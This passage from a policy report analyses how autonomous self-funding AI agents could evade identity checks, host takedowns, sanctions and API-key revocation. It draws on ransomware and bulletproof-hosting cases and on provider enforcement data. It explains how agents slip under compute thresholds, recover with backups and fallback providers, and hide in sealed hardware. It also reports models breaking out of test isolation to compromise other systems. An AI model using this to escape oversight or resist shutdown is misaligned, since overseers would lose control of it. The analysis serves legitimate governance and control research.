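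Both texts would let the department write controls, but neither is an identity rule. The Senate's would apply to the governments, companies and people of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. To comply, a provider would have to learn something about its customers. But an agent with no known owner has no nationality or headquarters, so a provider could not tell whether the controls applied to it.

Without waiting for Congress, the department restricted transfers of chips, rather than the rental of computing power, in a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing to certain companies. These are companies based in China or other countries under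 a US arms embargo, or whose ultimate parent is based there. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. Linked data centres count together. Those already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

In practice, this requires some operators to find out where their largest customers are headquartered. A condition for certain chip exports to China goes further, requiring the company that receives the chips to use "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep unauthorized parties from using them remotely, according to the Federal Register. A bill from June 2026, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Such reports could in principle cover a misbehaving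 agent, though the bill's sponsors were concerned with China.

### A scheme for large customers, tried on agents

Egan and Heim proposed their scheme in 2023 to help the government see who was building the most powerful models. Cloud companies bill for AI chips by the hour, so they can convert a customer's hours into a total number of arithmetic operations without looking at the customer's data. When a project approached a set total, the provider would check the customer's registration, directors and beneficial owners, ask what the computing was for, and keep watching for changes. It would report high-risk customers to the government. Egan and Heim suggested initially setting the threshold at the amount of computing used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and revising it regularly. They put the cost of that training at about $50 million, so only a handful of developers would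 have had to prove who they were.

A footnote in the paper describes a hypothetical model that behaves like a computer worm and seeks more computing to copy itself. To guard against this, the paper proposes that providers make sure whoever gets access is a legitimate legal entity. But the scheme covers computing used to develop models, and the paper expressly sets aside computing used for inference. The scheme's threshold would also let almost any agent get computing without an identity check.

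Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, does roughly 10^15 operations a second at full speed and has 80 gigabytes of memory. The model with 400 billion parameters described earlier fills about 800 gigabytes, so sixteen H100s can hold it with room to work. Training GPT-4 took on the order of 10^25 operations. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) reports that regulatory proposals often set ceilings of 10^25 operations for training and 10^20 operations a second for a single cluster of chips. The paper's own plan for pausing AI development, which includes KYC for buyers of computing, is also about training.

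| Rule or proposal | Where it begins | Equivalent in H100 chips | An agent renting sixteen H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department's 2024 proposal | Any rented server, foreign customers only | None | Covered from the first day |
| Egan and Heim | GPT-4's training, taken as 10^25 operations | About 320 for a year | Reaches it after about 20 years |
| November 2026 export rule | 12,000,000 units, for companies based in embargoed countries | About 760 | About 2% of the threshold |
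| Cluster figure in Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^20 operations a second | About 100,000 | 0.016% of the threshold |

An agent that buys its inference rents no AI chips, so it would not reach any threshold in the last three rows. It would need only the small server, which rents for $9.99 a month. GPT-4's training cost as much as about five million of those monthly rentals.

Twenty copies of the sixteen-chip agent would together use 10^25 operations in a year. Under the scheme, a provider would detect this if it rented out all the chips and recognized the copies as a single customer. Egan and Heim foresee that developers may split a training run to stay below the threshold, as bank customers split deposits. They want providers to share information, though US antitrust law may limit how much competitors can share. An agent's copies would be spread across providers even without any intent to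 evade the scheme.

A lack of money would probably stop most such agents sooner. At an assumed price of $2 an hour per chip, sixteen chips cost $768 a day, nearly 28 times the $27.73 budget of the agent that buys its inference.

Lowering the threshold to reach agents would undo the scheme's main attraction. Egan and Heim argue that checking all AI computing would produce too much information to be useful and burden the whole industry, which seems right for their purpose. The amount of computing is a poor signal for agents, since a harmless company website and a self-funding agent can use the same kind of server. Another of their proposals fits agents better. They suggest treating a customer as high-risk if the source of its funding is unclear, and making it explain or lose access. A host could also ask this of a customer renting a $9.99 server, if it had a reason to single that customer out.

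### Duties outside the United States

Neither the EU's NIS2 directive nor its Digital Services Act makes a host establish who is renting a machine. NIS2 makes cloud and data-centre companies secure their own systems and report serious incidents. It also requires verified identity data from people who register domain names, but an agent can work from a server that has no domain. Under the Digital Services Act, online marketplaces must verify the traders who sell on them, and hosts must give the public a way to report illegal content. British cybersecurity rules for cloud companies also cover security and incidents rather than customer identity.

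India has gone further. In April 2022, its cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, directed data centres, cloud companies and sellers of virtual servers to record each customer's validated name, address and contact number, along with the customer's ownership and the purpose of the rental, and to keep these records for at least five years. The directions have no threshold, so on paper they cover the small servers that the American schemes miss.

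The same directions apply to VPN companies, which hide their customers' internet addresses. Several, including ExpressVPN and NordVPN, removed their servers from India instead of complying. The directions thus displaced suppliers to countries that require less customer information. VPN companies sell privacy and had more reason than most hosts to leave, so the case probably overstates how likely ordinary hosts are to leave. But an agent's access to compute depends less on what most hosts do than on whether a few remain that don't check identity.

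### Hosts that take cryptocurrency without a name

The two vendors described earlier, AgentMetal and the one in x402station's directory, are small businesses, and nobody has published how many machines they can supply. However, an agent that buys inference instead of running its own model needs only one machine.

Driving such hosts out of the market would raise the price of renting a server anonymously, but the server is a tiny part of this agent's budget. If the remaining hosts of this kind charged ten times as much, the agent's daily bill would rise 11%, from $27.73 to about $30.73. An agent renting sixteen chips would be worse off, because doubling its rent would add $768 a day, and a vendor that can supply sixteen fast, connected chips is easier for the authorities to find than one with a few spare virtual machines.

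A host that doesn't ask for customers' names may still respond to complaints, unlike a bulletproof host, which knowingly ignores them. It can suspend a server without knowing who rents it, as long as someone can identify the server. The host's suppliers may also be able to intervene. The vendor in x402station's directory runs its shop on a domain that belongs to Fly.io, a larger hosting company. Fly.io could take the shop offline, although servers already rented might be running elsewhere. If a small vendor resells a larger company's machines, the larger company can close the vendor's account and cut off every customer on it, including the harmless ones.

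### Decentralized markets and sealed hardware

In a decentralized compute market, customers rent machines from many independent owners. On Akash, one of the better-known markets, a customer posts a description of the machine it wants, owners bid for the job, and the winner draws its pay from a deposit the customer has placed on a blockchain. The lease ends when the deposit runs out. No central company has to approve the customer, so a rule requiring "the provider" to check identities would apply to each machine's owner, who may be a data centre or a hobbyist in another country.

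Every machine on a compute market has an owner who can end the lease or shut the machine down, and the owner's data centre, internet company or government can also have it cut off. The interruption may be brief, though, because an agent with money and a saved copy of its files can accept another bid within minutes. Advertised totals of machines on these markets overstate usable capacity, since a listed machine may be busy, offline or too weak. Suitable machines are scarcest for an agent that runs its own large model. The chips running the model must exchange data constantly, so sixteen chips spread across sixteen owners are little use, and the agent needs a single well-equipped host.

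An agent is also vulnerable because whoever runs a server can normally read everything on it. Sealed hardware, such as the trusted execution environments that Phala offers, addresses this weakness. When a program starts on such a machine, the chip computes a fingerprint of the code and signs it with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. A separate service checks the signature and fingerprint, and only then releases the agent's secrets, such as its wallet key. If the owner alters the program, the fingerprint changes and the service withholds the secrets.

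Some cloud companies sell "confidential compute" products, which prevent the host from seeing inside a customer's machine. The host can still ask for a passport when the customer signs up, but it can't look inside later to see whether the customer's program is an agent, or what the agent is doing. Egan and Heim addressed this problem by proposing that providers rely on what they can see from outside: how many chips a customer uses, for how long, and how they are connected. Those signs may reveal a large training run, but they reveal very little about an agent on one small server, whose traffic resembles that of many ordinary programs. A host that can observe less therefore depends more on what it learned when the customer signed up.

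The machine's owner can still switch it off. If the agent stored an encrypted copy of its files elsewhere, it can restart on another sealed machine, but only if the company or network that holds its secrets releases them there. The chip's manufacturer could also block the agent by ceasing to vouch for the chip, since a careful service would then release nothing to it. Revoking a chip affects every program on it, so a manufacturer would be reluctant to do this over a single agent. The seal can also be broken, and researchers with physical access have extracted keys from some of these machines.

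## Seizing and sanctioning hosts: the record from ransomware

A willing hosting company can shut down a customer's server in minutes. If it is unwilling, police, governments or the companies that connect it to the internet have to act instead. Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Like self-funding agents, ransomware gangs rent servers, often pay in cryptocurrency, and move when they lose a machine. But a gang has members who can go to prison, and an agent may not.

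### Taking a server from a customer who resists

Every server on the internet has an IP address, and public registers show which company holds that address. Anyone who gets spam or is attacked from a server can therefore complain to its host without knowing who rents the server. The host's terms of service normally let it suspend the server without a court order, and an ordinary host may do so within hours or days.

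Bulletproof hosts ignore complaints about their customers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *"Bulletproof" website domain seized in international law enforcement operation* (2026) describes one called Virtualine. From January 2026, police in three countries, an American child-protection centre and a victim's lawyer told Virtualine that it was hosting sexual images of children. Virtualine kept the customer and helped build a second site. It also advertised a protection plan under which, if police made an official request about a customer, it would move the customer's servers to an unrelated shell company and switch them back on.

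In October 2026, about nine months after the first notices, American prosecutors seized Virtualine's domain under a court order, which took down its sales site. The second site was still online when they announced the seizure. *Officials seize domain of top bulletproof hosting provider Virtualine* (Kapko, 2026) reports a warning from the blockchain analysis firm TRM Labs that a domain seizure doesn't show that the operator has stopped or that customers have lost their servers. An agent on a Virtualine machine might have noticed nothing until it tried to renew its rental.

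Investigators need legal authority to seize a server in the country where it stands, which may not be the host's country or the victim's. CircleID's *Dutch Police Seize Italian Internet Provider's Server at US Request* describes a case involving three countries. The investigation takes most of the time. Dutch police investigated Zservers, a bulletproof host, for a year before they raided its data centre (Warminsky, *Dutch police say they took down 127 servers*). A German-led investigation of a €4 million investment fraud ran for four years before police seized more than 100 servers (Muncaster, 2026, *Police Seize 100+ Servers After Four-Year Investment Fraud Investigation*).

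A seizure also gives the police whatever is on the disk. If an agent kept its wallet key there unencrypted, the police could take its money as well as its server.

Governments can also put the host on a sanctions list. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Global Bulletproof Hosting Service Enabling Cybercriminals and Technology Theft* explains that a U.S. listing freezes the host's property in the United States and generally forbids Americans to do business with it. The same applies to any company at least half owned by listed people or companies. A listing takes effect immediately, but it doesn't shut down the host's servers, so it works only if the host's suppliers and customers fear the penalties.

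Finally, the host can lose its connection. It reaches the rest of the internet through larger networks, called upstream carriers, and announces its IP addresses to them under a network number. If a carrier stops accepting the announcements, the host's servers can become unreachable within minutes, although they are still running. A host with a second carrier stays online. One carrier may serve a wide area: aurologic, for example, has connections in data centres across Germany, Finland and the Netherlands, according to the security company Recorded Future (2025).

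| Step | Who acts | How long it takes | What may keep running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse complaint | The host | Hours or days at an ordinary host; no result in nine months at Virtualine | The server, if the host ignores the complaint |
| Domain seizure | Prosecutors and a court | About nine months from the first notices to Virtualine | The servers behind the website |
| Server seizure | Police where the machine stands | One year of investigation for Zservers, four for the German-led case | The customer's machines elsewhere |
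| Sanctions on the host | A government | Immediate once announced | Any server whose suppliers ignore the sanctions or are outside their reach |
| Loss of connection | Carriers, or the registry that assigns addresses | Minutes once a carrier decides to act | Servers that have another carrier |

### Hosts that moved before or after the sanctions

The hosting company Zservers had advertised that customers could commit crimes from its machines, pay in cryptocurrency and stay anonymous if police asked about them. The United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned it on February 11 and 12, 2025, and linked it to the ransomware gang LockBit. Dutch police followed almost immediately, taking 127 servers from a data centre in Amsterdam on February 12, but announced no arrests.

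Stark Industries, a host that the EU accused of supporting Russian cyberattacks, had much more warning. Recorded Future's *One Step Ahead* reconstructs its moves from internet address records:

- **April 10, 2025:** Stark's Russian operations begin moving to UFO Hosting, a Moscow company less than two months old. Most of the address transfers follow on April 13.
- **May 8:** Radio Free Europe reports, from a leaked EU document, that Stark's two owners are on the next sanctions list.
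- **May 13 to 16:** A new company, PQ Hosting Plus, appears in the address registry and takes over Stark's main network number.
- **May 20:** The EU sanctions Stark and its owners.
- **May 29:** Stark's parent company announces that it has become THE.Hosting. The new name belongs to WorkTitans, a Dutch company that presents itself as a recruitment firm.
- **June 24:** WorkTitans has its own network number.

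Recorded Future concluded that the sanctions on Stark were largely ineffective and caused no lasting disruption. It argued that a host with its own registry accounts can easily transfer its IP addresses to a new company unless RIPE NCC, the registry for Europe and the Middle East, intervenes. In September 2025, the security news site KrebsOnSecurity pointed out that the sanctions had also missed MIRhosting, a Dutch company that was one of Stark's main links to the internet.

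On May 18, 2026, almost a year after the sanctions, the Dutch financial crime service FIOD arrested two men on suspicion of violating them, searched three businesses and two data centres, and seized more than 800 servers. The Record's *Dutch authorities arrest men suspected of providing infrastructure for Russian cyber operations* (2026) reports that MIRhosting denied the allegations and suspended service to WorkTitans. Customers of THE.Hosting received a message that the data on their servers was lost and unrecoverable, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2026).

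Even so, much of the network stayed online. The security company ELLIO runs decoy machines that record who is probing the internet for weaknesses. Its *Sanctioned, Seized, Still Scanning* counted 20 THE.Hosting addresses probing the decoys on the day of the raid, 28 the next day and 32 the day after. On May 26, the network was still announcing 484 blocks of addresses, so it evidently had a working connection. About a third of the address ranges that ELLIO had seen it use in the previous 90 days had gone offline, and none had reappeared under another network number.

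ELLIO's description of the operation as having "shrunk, not relocated" seems fair, though eight days is a short time to judge. ELLIO's decoys also measure only probing, and the company thinks at least some of it came from a single customer. A customer whose server was among the 800 fared much worse than the figures for the whole network suggest.

The US Treasury sanctioned Aeza, a host in St. Petersburg, on July 1, 2025, along with two affiliated companies, a British front company and four of Aeza's leaders. Russian police had already arrested two of Aeza's owners over an online drug market, but a third owner was running the company in their absence. On July 20, the security company Silent Push detected Aeza's IP addresses moving to a new network number, which had come into use on July 10 and belonged to Hypercore, a British company. The number soon covered more than 2,100 addresses.

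Baker McKenzie's *US, UK and Australia jointly sanction Russian cybercrime service providers* reports that the United States and Britain sanctioned Hypercore as a front for Aeza on November 19, 2025. Aeza had taken 19 days to move to Hypercore. A private company spotted the move the day it happened, but the governments took another four months to respond.

The same announcement covered Media Land, another St. Petersburg host, and its sister company ML Cloud. The Record's *US, allies sanction Russian bulletproof hosting services for ransomware support* says Media Land had served LockBit and two other ransomware gangs. American agencies also published a guide for internet providers that day. They hoped to make bulletproof hosting so unreliable that criminals would have to use ordinary hosts, which respond to victims and the police.

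### Counting attacks after a seizure

The best-measured takedowns are of websites that sell denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a target with traffic until it stops responding. Subscriptions start at a few dollars. Many of the attacks are relayed through misconfigured machines, and researchers can count these attacks by setting up decoys that look like such machines.

On December 19, 2018, the FBI seized the domains of 15 sites that sold DDoS attacks. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) measured the effect. The researchers had earlier bought attacks from four such sites and aimed them at their own equipment to learn what the traffic looked like. They then searched for similar traffic in the records of an internet exchange and two carriers. Traffic to the machines that amplify the attacks dropped immediately after the seizure, but the researchers found no significant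 change in the traffic reaching victims or in the number of attacks. One seized site soon reopened under a new domain.

Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, studied a larger campaign. On December 14, 2022, the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to 48 sites, about half of the sites then operating. A second round on May 5, 2023 took 13 domains from 11 sites, nine of which had already lost a domain in the first. The seized domains led to a page that the researchers ran, so they could count the visitors who still came.

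After the first round, 25 of the 48 sites came back, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 sites in the second round came back, with a median time of 42 hours. The operators were getting quicker at registering a new domain and putting a site on it. However, the revived sites together drew 80% to 90% fewer visits than the originals.

Vu and colleagues looked for a drop in attacks in data from two networks of decoys (HOPSCOTCH and AmpPot), alerts from customers of the security company NETSCOUT, and the sites' self-reported totals. Attacks rise and fall with the seasons, so a simple before-and-after comparison could mislead. To account for this, they fitted a negative binomial regression, a standard model for counts, in which a takedown with coefficient β multiplies the expected number of attacks by e^β. For HOPSCOTCH, β was −0.499, and e^−0.499 is about 0.61, so there were 39% fewer attacks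 than expected from the trend and the season.

| Record of attacks | Weekly attacks before | Weekly attacks after | Simple drop | Drop allowing for trend and season |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HOPSCOTCH | 45,000 | 25,000 | 44% | 39% |
| AmpPot | 80,000 | 40,000 | 50% | 43% |
| NETSCOUT (only the type of attack these sites mostly sell) | 100,000 | 70,000 | 30% | 16% |
| The sites' own totals | 55 million | 45 million | 18% | 13% |

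Vu and colleagues summarize the first round's effect as a drop of 20% to 40% that lasted at most about six weeks. This may overstate the effect, because attacks often decline around Christmas. The second round had no statistically significant effect in any of the four records.

The recovery shows that activity moved to other services instead of ending. The two largest sites, which accounted for more than half of self-reported attacks, survived both rounds. New small sites made up the rest. Buyers remain after a seizure removes sellers, and about a quarter of the visitors to the seized domains tried more than one.

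Pressure from private companies can fail in the same way. Vu and colleagues mention a harassment forum that recovered a few months after several technology companies tried to shut it down in late 2022.

### Emotet, LockBit and Endgame

Emotet was a network of infected computers that other criminals, including ransomware gangs, paid to use. In January 2021, police from eight countries took over several hundred of the servers that controlled it. Police used those servers to send the infected computers a program that removed Emotet in April. Emotet returned that November with help from another criminal network, whose operators installed it on computers they had already infected.

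LockBit leased its ransomware to affiliates, who carried out the attacks and shared the ransoms. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) cites about 1,700 attacks in the United States between January 2020 and May 2023, which brought in $91 million. In February 2024, an operation led by Britain's National Crime Agency seized LockBit's servers and took control of its website, but the gang was running again within a week.

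LockBit's income did not recover so easily. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, found that LockBit took in about 79% less in the second half of 2024 than in the first. The average payout to an affiliate fell from about $30,000 in 2024 to $5,000 in 2025, according to figures in *Toward Quantitative Modeling*.

LockBit replaced its servers in days, so losing them can't explain its decline. Police had also obtained information about its affiliates and greeted them by username when they logged in to the seized system. In May 2024, police named the man they believe runs the gang, and the United States offered up to $10 million for information leading to his arrest. Affiliates now had reason to think working with LockBit would expose them, and many went to rivals such as RansomHub, so LockBit's decline is partly displacement too.

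Since May 2024, European and American police have targeted the tools that ransomware gangs use to get into computers, in a series of actions called Operation Endgame. They took down more than 100 servers in the first action, about 300 in May 2025 and over 1,000 that November. Some of the targeted programs returned. Researchers saw Bumblebee again about five months after the first action, and DanaBot six months after the second.

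Police are still using the method. *Justice Department strips malware blamed for US cyberattacks* (Phillips, 2026) reports that in November 2026 American authorities removed a similar tool, Gootloader, from more than 100 servers and seized domains that spread it. The authorities blame it for attacks on at least 44 American victims. It's too early to say whether Gootloader will return.

Sanctions can also come after a takedown. European police took down First VPN, a service that hid ransomware gangs' locations, in May 2026, and the United States sanctioned it by mid-July, according to SC Media's *U.S. sanctions VPN provider and cryptor seller for aiding ransomware gangs* (2026). Sanctions imposed in this order make it harder for the operator to hire new suppliers, without warning the operator to move before the takedown.

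### Why ransom payments fell

Ransomware gangs collected about $1 billion worldwide in 2023, according to a British government figure quoted by the law firm Willkie (2025). Chainalysis puts the 2023 total at $1.25 billion. It first estimated about $814 million for 2024, then raised that to about $892 million after identifying more of the gangs' wallets. Its first estimate for 2025 was about $820 million, roughly a third below its 2023 figure, and may also rise.

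The fall began in the same year as the LockBit operation, but other changes may also explain it. The leaders of BlackCat, another large gang, disappeared in March 2024 with a $22 million ransom, part of which they owed to an affiliate. Victims have also become less willing to pay. Coveware, a company that negotiates with gangs, found that about a quarter of its cases ended in payment in late 2024, compared with 85% in early 2019. Better backups are one reason, because a company that can restore its own files doesn't need to buy a decryption key.

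Ransomware gangs listed about 50% more victims on their websites in 2025, while ransom payments fell. The rise is evidence against the idea that takedowns prevented attacks, although gangs sometimes exaggerate. Payments also dropped sharply in 2022, then reached a record in 2023.

Takedowns may still have helped indirectly. Police found that LockBit's servers held data stolen from victims who had paid to have it deleted, which gave later victims a good reason not to pay.

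### How much carries over to agents

Most agents probably run on ordinary hosts, which are cheaper and easier to find than bulletproof ones. If so, they are already on the kind of host that the American guide was meant to push criminals toward, and a single complaint might be enough to get one suspended. An agent that sends spam or attacks other machines reveals its IP address to its victims, who can then complain, but one that earns its money by writing blog posts may never give anyone a reason to. Its host would also need grounds for suspending a customer that pays its bills and causes no visible trouble.

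Seizure is too slow to catch an agent that moves between servers. An agent that switched every 30 days would have used twelve servers during the year that Dutch police investigated Zservers. A raid makes more sense against a host that shelters many agents, or many criminals and a few agents.

Losing a server can also hurt an agent more than it hurts a gang. A gang's members can rebuild after a raid because they still know how their business works, but an agent with no copy elsewhere can't be rebuilt. If such an agent had been running on one of the seized THE.Hosting servers, it would have ended that day, and its money could never have been spent unless somebody else had its wallet key. An agent with an up-to-date copy elsewhere, and something running there to restart it, could be back sooner than the 19 hours typical of the DDoS sites.

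We therefore can't use these studies to estimate a survival rate for agents. About half of the DDoS sites in the first round never came back, largely because their operators chose to stop. One operator wrote about the risk of further police action, and another went looking for programming jobs. LockBit's affiliates left because they feared exposure. A program with no operator wouldn't stop for these reasons, since it has no career to protect and can't go to prison.

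If an agent has a human operator, the threat of arrest can still deter that person, but an arrest may not stop the agent. Aeza kept operating after two of its owners were arrested because a third could run it, and an agent with money in its own wallet might not need anyone to take over.

Reputation matters for agents that live on their current income. Suppose the blog-writing agent described earlier, which made $28.57 a day and spent about $27.73, lost its website and its income then fell by 80%, in line with the lower end of the fall in visits to the revived DDoS sites. It would earn $5.71 a day and lose about $22 a day. With $200 saved, it would last nine days on its new server. An agent living on a large balance, as the original Spore.fun agent could, would lose nothing this way.

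Some customers of the DDoS sites were programs. Vu and colleagues saw software still sending orders to sites months after they were seized, apparently because nobody had noticed that the orders were failing. An agent built on a language model would be more likely to read the error message and look for another supplier, so the older software's slow reaction is a poor guide to how long a takedown would delay an agent.

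Agents that break into machines instead of renting them are more like Emotet than like a host's customers. Police could remove Emotet from many computers at once because they all took commands from the same servers. If an agent's copies all took instructions from one server, whoever seized it might be able to shut them all down. Copies that ran independently would have to be removed one machine at a time, which can take years. Vu and colleagues note that millions of computers still had the Conficker worm years after defenders had cut it off from its controllers.

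Sanctions on a host don't depend on who its customers are, so they apply to agents much as they do to gangs. They could work better against an agent that runs its own large model. Stark and Aeza could move by reassigning addresses and signing up new front companies, and their customers needed only ordinary servers. Fewer data centres own enough connected AI chips to run a large model, and they have more to lose by accepting a customer that another host has just expelled.

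## Revoking API keys and access to models

An agent that buys inference sends an API key with every request, and the model provider can stop accepting that key within seconds, without a court order or help from the agent's host. But a self-funding agent can try other providers, so the effect of a ban depends on whether any of them will sell to it and whether it could run its own model.

### What a ban stops and what it leaves

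The provider's server checks the API key on each request and returns an error if the key has been revoked. Revoking one key stops only the programs that use it, and the account holder can create another. A ban closes the account and disables all its keys. A seller that accepts a wallet's signature instead of a key, as Venice does, can refuse requests signed by that wallet.

Revoking an API key changes nothing on the agent's own server. The agent's instructions, notes and wallet key stay on the disk, and its money stays at its address. According to *Personality Self-Replicators*, an essay from early 2026 about agents that spread by copying themselves, the files that distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another total about 50 kilobytes. Anyone with those files and a working API key can start the agent again. If the model provider bans the agent on the tenth day of a 30-day server rental, its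 owner has 20 days to log in and supply a new API key before the host may delete the disk.

An agent that loses access to its model may be unable to switch to another provider, because it normally uses the model to decide how to handle errors. Recovery then depends on ordinary code that somebody, perhaps the agent, wrote beforehand. A program with a list of backup providers and a funded account at one of them can switch in seconds. Without such a list, the program will probably repeat the failed request until its server rental ends or a person steps in.

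Revoking keys or model access easily stops an agent that isn't prepared for it, but may barely disrupt one that is. *Personality Self-Replicators* makes the same objection to relying on model providers to stop agents, since an agent's owner can set it up to use any model from any company. An agent that already runs an open-weight model on rented chips has no key for a model provider to revoke.

### How fast a provider can act

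OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides the company's safeguards into those for research, staff use and release to customers. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system for internal research that halts a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it.

*OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网), describes how OpenAI's Control Room stops a job. Monitoring models read the reasoning and actions of a model in training, and can raise an alert or pause the job. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's ID to Control Room. The next time the job requests inference, the software that runs the model checks the job's permission and refuses. This can take up to 35 seconds because servers cache recent permissions, and OpenAI is trying to remove the delay. If Control Room fails or somebody tampers with it, the servers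 refuse all the requests it governs until it is working again.

A company may want to cut off access to a model because the model has broken into other systems. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes internal cybersecurity tests in which OpenAI's models got past the controls that isolated them and compromised parts of the company's research systems and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. Even after an agent has broken into someone else's machines, the provider can stop it by shutting off the model, as long as the model still runs on the provider's chips.

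OpenAI has advantages with its research jobs that it lacks with customers, because it knows about every research job and none gets output without permission. A customer's agent is one account among many, and its requests normally go through unless something looks wrong. The 35-second figure doesn't apply to customers. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI has separate takedown and emergency procedures for its public services.

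Providers take far longer to notice misuse by customers than to act on it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who used one stolen API key for roughly three weeks to attack more organizations. In September 2025, Anthropic took about ten days to map a suspected Chinese state hacking campaign, banning accounts as it identified them. Eliminating a 35-second delay would make no practical difference when an account goes unnoticed for three weeks.

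### How providers find accounts to close

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists four sources of leads: automated detection tools, the company's enforcement team, intelligence partners and public information. Investigators then review the activity, try to work out who is behind it, and ban the accounts involved.

The cases in Anthropic's report show which clues help. One investigation began when a classifier, a program that checks requests for dangerous content, blocked a grant application for research on making a virus more transmissible. Another involved an account opened with a random email address shortly before it was used. Its logins came through the same intermediary computers as a group of accounts Anthropic had already banned. The network in a third case often used disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards.

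These clues work best against customers who break the rules in their requests or open many accounts, and a single agent may do neither. Anthropic found a network of dating apps that used more than 4,700 AI personas to talk to at least 25,000 people in two weeks, while telling them that everyone on the service was human. The instructions to the model looked like those for ordinary role-play, and no single conversation revealed the deception. An agent that writes blog posts for money would be even harder to detect, since it might not be deceiving anyone.

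The number of requests is also little help in identifying autonomous agents. An agent that takes one step a minute sends 1,440 requests a day, which is no more than a busy programmer's tools might send.

A provider also needs a reason to close the account. The reasons listed in Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* are repeated violations of its usage policy, signing up from an unsupported location and breaches of its terms of service. An agent that signed up by itself would probably breach the terms, because no person or company agreed to them. If its owner signed up and then lost interest, the provider would have a weaker case until the agent did something wrong.

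Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2025). The January 2026 edition gives 1.45 million for the second half, and the July 2026 edition gives 11.4 million for the first half of 2026, almost eight times as many. The totals include banned users of every kind, and a few operators may have created many of the accounts in bulk. The totals show that Anthropic can close millions of accounts, but not how long each one lasted or whether any belonged to a self-funding agent.

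Some of the bans are mistakes. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, equal to about 11% of the number of appeals. *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, a customer's post from April 2026, describes a whole company losing access. Its administrators could no longer see usage or billing, and had to guess which conversations had caused the ban. A provider that banned accounts merely for behaving like agents would make many more mistakes, because businesses now run agents for ordinary work.

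Other providers have published less that is relevant to agents. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since it began reporting on misuse in February 2024. According to Anthropic, Google published a report in 2026 on attempts to copy its models' abilities. Microsoft's most detailed case is a lawsuit over stolen keys. No provider has publicly described cutting off a self-funding agent. The operators in Anthropic's cases are people or organizations, even where AI agents did nearly all the work.

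### Identity checks by model providers

OpenAI and Anthropic now check some customers' identities more strictly than most hosts do. For API Organization Verification, OpenAI asks for an original government photo ID and sometimes a selfie to compare with it. It does not accept scans or digital IDs. Businesses may have to supply registration documents and explain how they intend to use the service.

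Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes a similar check by an outside company, Persona. The customer needs the physical ID document and a phone with a camera, and may have to take a live selfie. A person acting for an organization has to show ID as well. Anthropic introduced the check for some consumer accounts in April 2026, according to Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID*.

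An agent can't pass an ID check that uses a camera, but a person can pass it for the agent, as with hosts. OpenAI's limit of one verified account or organization per person is more useful than the check itself, because it stops a helper from verifying several. Techzine's *OpenAI set to require ID verification for access to future AI models* reported that when OpenAI announced its check in April 2025, one ID could verify an organization every 90 days, or about four a year.

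If an agent's accounts each lasted three weeks, as the criminals' stolen key did, the agent would go through about 17 a year. If every account required verification, it would need 17 willing people or 17 convincing false identities, a serious obstacle for a program earning $28 a day.

But most customers don't have to verify their identity. OpenAI asks for verification only before giving access to certain products, features or models, and customers who fail can keep using what they already have. Anthropic is introducing its check for "a few use cases". An agent that can cover its costs using an ordinary model may therefore never be asked to verify.

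### How quickly banned customers return

Determined customers come back after a ban. Research on making a virus more transmissible led Anthropic to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. In May 2026, Anthropic banned all associated accounts and worked with partners to take down the relay networks that disguised where the requests came from. The operator regained access within days, and within weeks it was developing the platform through consumer subscriptions under new identities.

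Anthropic also describes two large pools of fraudulent accounts, which it attributes to operators affiliated with Alibaba who were collecting Claude's answers to train Alibaba's models. When Anthropic banned the nearly 5,000 accounts in the first pool, the operators quickly moved their traffic to the second. Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges across the campaign between May and July 2026.

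Qu and colleagues give a condition for when copying lets a family of agents survive:

λ_spawn > λ_takedown

The first term is the rate at which the family starts new copies, and the second is the rate at which others shut copies down. A similar comparison works for accounts. If an agent can open one account every 30 days and each lasts 21 days, it has access to a model at most 70% of the time. It earns nothing during the other nine days, so an agent with a thin profit margin could run out of money even though it can replace each banned account.

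The operators in Anthropic's cases could open accounts much faster than that. They had staff, money and suppliers of false identities, and Alibaba's campaign needed thousands of accounts at once. An agent needs only one account, so it is harder to notice, but it has far less help replacing that account after a ban. These cases are good evidence that a ban seldom keeps out an organization that badly wants access, but weaker evidence about an agent working alone, which might be unable to pass an identity check that requires a selfie.

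### Stolen keys and resold access

A stolen API key lets an agent use a model without passing an identity check or paying the bill, so freezing the money of an agent that relied on stolen keys wouldn't cut off its access. But the key still belongs to a real customer's account, and either the customer or the provider can end the agent's access by revoking the key.

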